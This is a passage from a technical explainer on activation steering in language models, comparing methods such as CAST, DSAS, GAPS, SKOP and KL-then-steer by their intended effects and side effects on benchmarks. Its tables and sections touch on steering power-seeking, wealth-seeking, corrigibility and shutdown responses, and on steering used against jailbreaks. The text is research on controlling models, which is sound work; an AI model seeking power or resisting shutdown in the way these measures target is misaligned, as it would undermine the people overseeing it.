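2. Run the unsteered model on prompts from several kinds of use. Save the activations at the steering site and four or five layers later, and have a judge score the responses for each behaviour.
3. Fit $W$ and one probe per behaviour, and set aside behaviours whose probe is unreliable.
4. Calculate the forecasts and rank the behaviours by size, ignoring the sign.
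5. Steer the model and measure the top half of the list. Also measure the behaviours set aside and any whose change would be serious, such as refusal, whatever their forecast.

In the paper's tests, the top half contained 62 to 69% of the largest effects, so about a third would still be missed without the last part of step 5. All these figures rely on the judge's scores, and a human rater agreed with those closely enough to meet the researchers' standard on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

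### Steering only when a condition holds

The simplest restriction is to leave most inputs unsteered. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced CAST, which uses a second vector, the condition vector, to recognise prompts that should trigger steering. CAST compares the model's activations on the prompt with this vector once, in the first pass. If they match closely enough, it adds the behaviour vector in every later pass. Without the condition, a refusal vector makes the model refuse harmless requests too. According to the paper, the method is very sensitive to its settings.

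*Don't Lose Focus* measured the drawbacks of CAST and several other restrictions on Llama-3.1-8B. A judge scored the first three behaviours in the table from 1 to 4, and truthfulness is out of 100. General ability is the unweighted average of four benchmarks covering instruction following, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Corrigibility | Truthfulness | General ability |
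|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 1.71 | 1.94 | 46.1 | 59.6 |
| Difference of means (CAA) | 2.49 | 2.10 | 2.79 | 76.8 | 20.3 |
| With a condition (CAST) | 2.04 | 1.92 | 2.28 | 58.2 | 38.9 |
| Selected dimensions (SADI) | 2.58 | 2.21 | 2.49 | 75.9 | 45.4 |
| Attention queries (DISCO-Q) | 2.55 | 2.06 | 3.22 | 66.1 | 26.6 |
| Attention queries with projection (SKOP) | 2.51 | 2.10 | 3.19 | 65.9 | 55.5 |

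CAST roughly halved the damage to general ability but kept only 32 to 54% of the gains from unconditional steering. If effect and damage both shrink in proportion to strength, a weaker vector would have done about as well. The condition presumably failed to separate the benchmark questions from the prompts that needed steering. The table also disadvantages the unrestricted methods, because the researchers set each method to the strength with the greatest effect on the target.

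Conditional steering seems to work better when the unwanted behaviour is easy to recognise in the text. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) introduced DSAS, which adjusts the steering strength at each token according to how strongly a probe detects the behaviour, instead of turning steering on or off. *GAPS* compared DSAS and CAST on toxic text and found that both preserved fluency better than unconditional steering at the same level of toxicity.

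The gates that *GAPS* adds also control each dimension of the activation separately. Suppose a dimension averages 2 on toxic text and 0 on other text, with the same spread around each. The gate lets the vector change that dimension only while its value is above 1, where the text is more likely to be toxic. Below 1, pushing the value further would change the activation without making the output any less toxic.

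To compare methods fairly, the researchers allowed perplexity (how poorly the model predicts ordinary text) to rise by at most 5% and the probability of the right answer on MMLU to fall by at most 3%. Within these limits, DSAS cut the share of toxic outputs from Gemma-3 4B from 6.5% to 3.5%, and adding the gates cut it to 0.5%. On Qwen-3 1.7B, DSAS cut the share from 6.4% to 4.1%, and adding the gates cut it to 2.3%. Here the restriction increased control because it allowed a stronger vector within the same limits. The researchers chose each steering strength using the same scores they report, so the lowest figures are probably a little optimistic.

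### Projecting out unwanted directions

An operator can also remove the part of the vector that affects other behaviours, but that part is hard to identify. Making two steering directions perpendicular does not stop one behaviour from affecting the other, as the thoroughness example shows. Under the forecasting rule, a vector perpendicular to $W^{\top}r_j$ has a forecast of zero for behaviour $j$, so the operator could remove the component along $W^{\top}r_j$ instead. These forecasts are so approximate that the operator would still have to measure the result.

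*Don't Lose Focus* studied a case where the mathematics is simpler. It steers the queries of attention heads, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens a head attends to. A head compares its query with a key vector $k_j$ for each token $j$, so adding $\lambda r$ to the query changes the score of token $a$ relative to token $b$ by an amount proportional to

$$\lambda\, r\cdot(k_a - k_b)$$

If $r$ is perpendicular to every such difference, neither attention nor the model's behaviour changes, so full protection would remove all control. In practice, removing only the directions that accounted for 20% of the variation in keys eliminated most of the steering effect.

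SKOP, the paper's method, removes much less. For ordinary tasks, it finds the few tokens that receive 80% of a head's attention and the directions that separate their keys from the other tokens' keys. It then removes these directions from the steering vector, but only in the 20% of heads where the vector would disturb attention most. The steered head can still shift attention among the important tokens. In the table, SKOP had nearly the same effect as the unrestricted version (DISCO-Q) but lost about 4 points of general ability instead of 33.

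In mathematics, the model's accuracy was 75.2% without steering, 66.6% with SKOP and 22.5% with DISCO-Q, the unrestricted version. With DISCO-Q, the model often overlooked numbers in the question, for instance responding that the price of a pizza was missing when the question gave it. In one test, which steered the model to put its answers in quotation marks, SKOP succeeded less often than DISCO-Q with prompts of 1,000 tokens (84.6% compared with 88.5%) but more often with prompts of 16,000 tokens (71.6% compared with 36.4%).

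A softer version of projection penalises shifts in some directions more than in others. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) argues that most methods treat a shift in any direction as equally harmful. It measures the damage as the expected shift towards directions other than the target. On Qwen2.5-14B, this measure's correlation with accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. If $C$ is the average of $xx^{\top}$ over the directions $x$ to protect, the expected squared shift from adding $u$ to the activation is $u^{\top}Cu$. The $u$ that minimises this shift while moving the activation a fixed distance along the target direction $v$ is proportional to $C^{-1}v$, the same form that ROME uses to protect other facts.

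### Penalising changes on unrelated prompts

Instead of changing the vector, Stickland and colleagues change the model so that the vector does less harm. Their method, KL-then-steer, fine-tunes the model on ordinary requests while adding random steering vectors. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the steered model's word probabilities are from those of the original, unsteered model:

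$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{steered model}_v(x)\ \|\ \text{original model}(x)\big)\right]$$

A model that learned this perfectly on all inputs would ignore steering. Stickland and colleagues found that their model still responded to steering on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), which they attribute to jailbreaks being so unlike the training requests. The best version of their method prevented 44% of the jailbreaks that worked on the original Llama-2-chat-7B and lowered the model's score on open-ended conversation by only 1.5%.

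The method is most useful as a backup when the test for deciding which prompts to steer is unreliable. The researchers planned to steer only suspicious prompts, but the lightweight probe they used to find them was chosen for recognising just over 60% of ordinary conversation prompts as safe. With such a probe, many harmless requests get steered, so steering them needs to do little damage. But the operator has to fine-tune the model first, and avoiding fine-tuning is one of steering's main attractions. The control that remains also depends on future problem prompts looking different from the training requests.

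### Limiting strength

Lowering the steering strength reduces side effects, but it doesn't necessarily improve the trade-off between them and the intended effect. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* found that behaviours changed roughly in proportion to strength while the text stayed coherent, so halving the strength would roughly halve both the intended effect and the side effects. Limiting the strength matters more at high strengths, where damage can keep growing after the target behaviour has stopped improving. When *Don't Lose Focus* steered attention queries strongly towards wealth-seeking or corrigibility, the model's general ability fell to nearly zero.

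A fixed limit also steers some inputs more strongly than they need. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) sets the strength separately for each prompt. A classifier first decides whether the prompt concerns shutdown. If it does, the system tries up to five strengths and uses the smallest one that changes the response enough and passes a check on the model's output probabilities. This requires running the model several times for one answer, and the tests covered only one very small model.

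In SteerScope, very weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests. On the 2B model, reversing the vector eliminated some of the MMLU gains or turned them into losses. The effect of a small disturbance alone should not depend on its direction like this, so the steered concepts seem to share something with the abilities being tested.

### Sparse and low-rank steering

Changing fewer dimensions should disturb the model less, but the results depend on how a method chooses them. In the Llama comparison, SADI, which selects the dimensions that best distinguish the two sets of examples, matched the plain difference of means on most targets and kept more than twice as much general ability. AUSteer, which steers ten selected components, had no measurable effect on concept expression in SteerScope at its chosen strength. It also had almost no side effects, so a benchmark that measured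 only side effects would rank it near the top.

*GAPS* allows a cleaner comparison, because its static gate only removes dimensions that barely distinguish the two kinds of text. This gate alone improved the result within the budget in 6 of 8 settings. It made the result worse in the other two, which both involved removing a concept from Gemma's output. The gate that responds to the current activation did better in 7 of the 8, so choosing when to change a dimension seems to matter more than choosing which dimensions can be changed.

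Low-rank methods, which confine the change to a small subspace, can keep most of their control, but this restriction evidently doesn't prevent side effects. LoReFT used only four dimensions at each of four layers and came close to A-PSR's effect on the 2B model. However, it reduced relevance almost four times as much as the written prompt did.

### Choosing a strength and reporting the curve

The following procedure makes the choice of strength easier to check:

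1. Decide on the target score, the side-effect scores and the largest acceptable loss on each before steering. Include the behaviours that the forecast flags.
2. Measure the unsteered model, a well-written prompt and a random direction on the same inputs.
3. Sweep the strength from zero until the text degenerates. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* stopped where perplexity had risen by 20% or the text became too repetitive.
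4. Choose the smallest strength that achieves the required effect within every limit. If none does, or if the prompt achieves the same effect with less damage, don't steer.
5. Test the chosen strength on new prompts, including other languages and kinds of task, since a hidden pathway may affect behaviour only in some contexts.
6. Report the target and each side effect at every strength, with intervals, along with any weighted average. If a condition controls the steering, also report how often it applies the vector to the wrong prompts and how often it misses the right ones.
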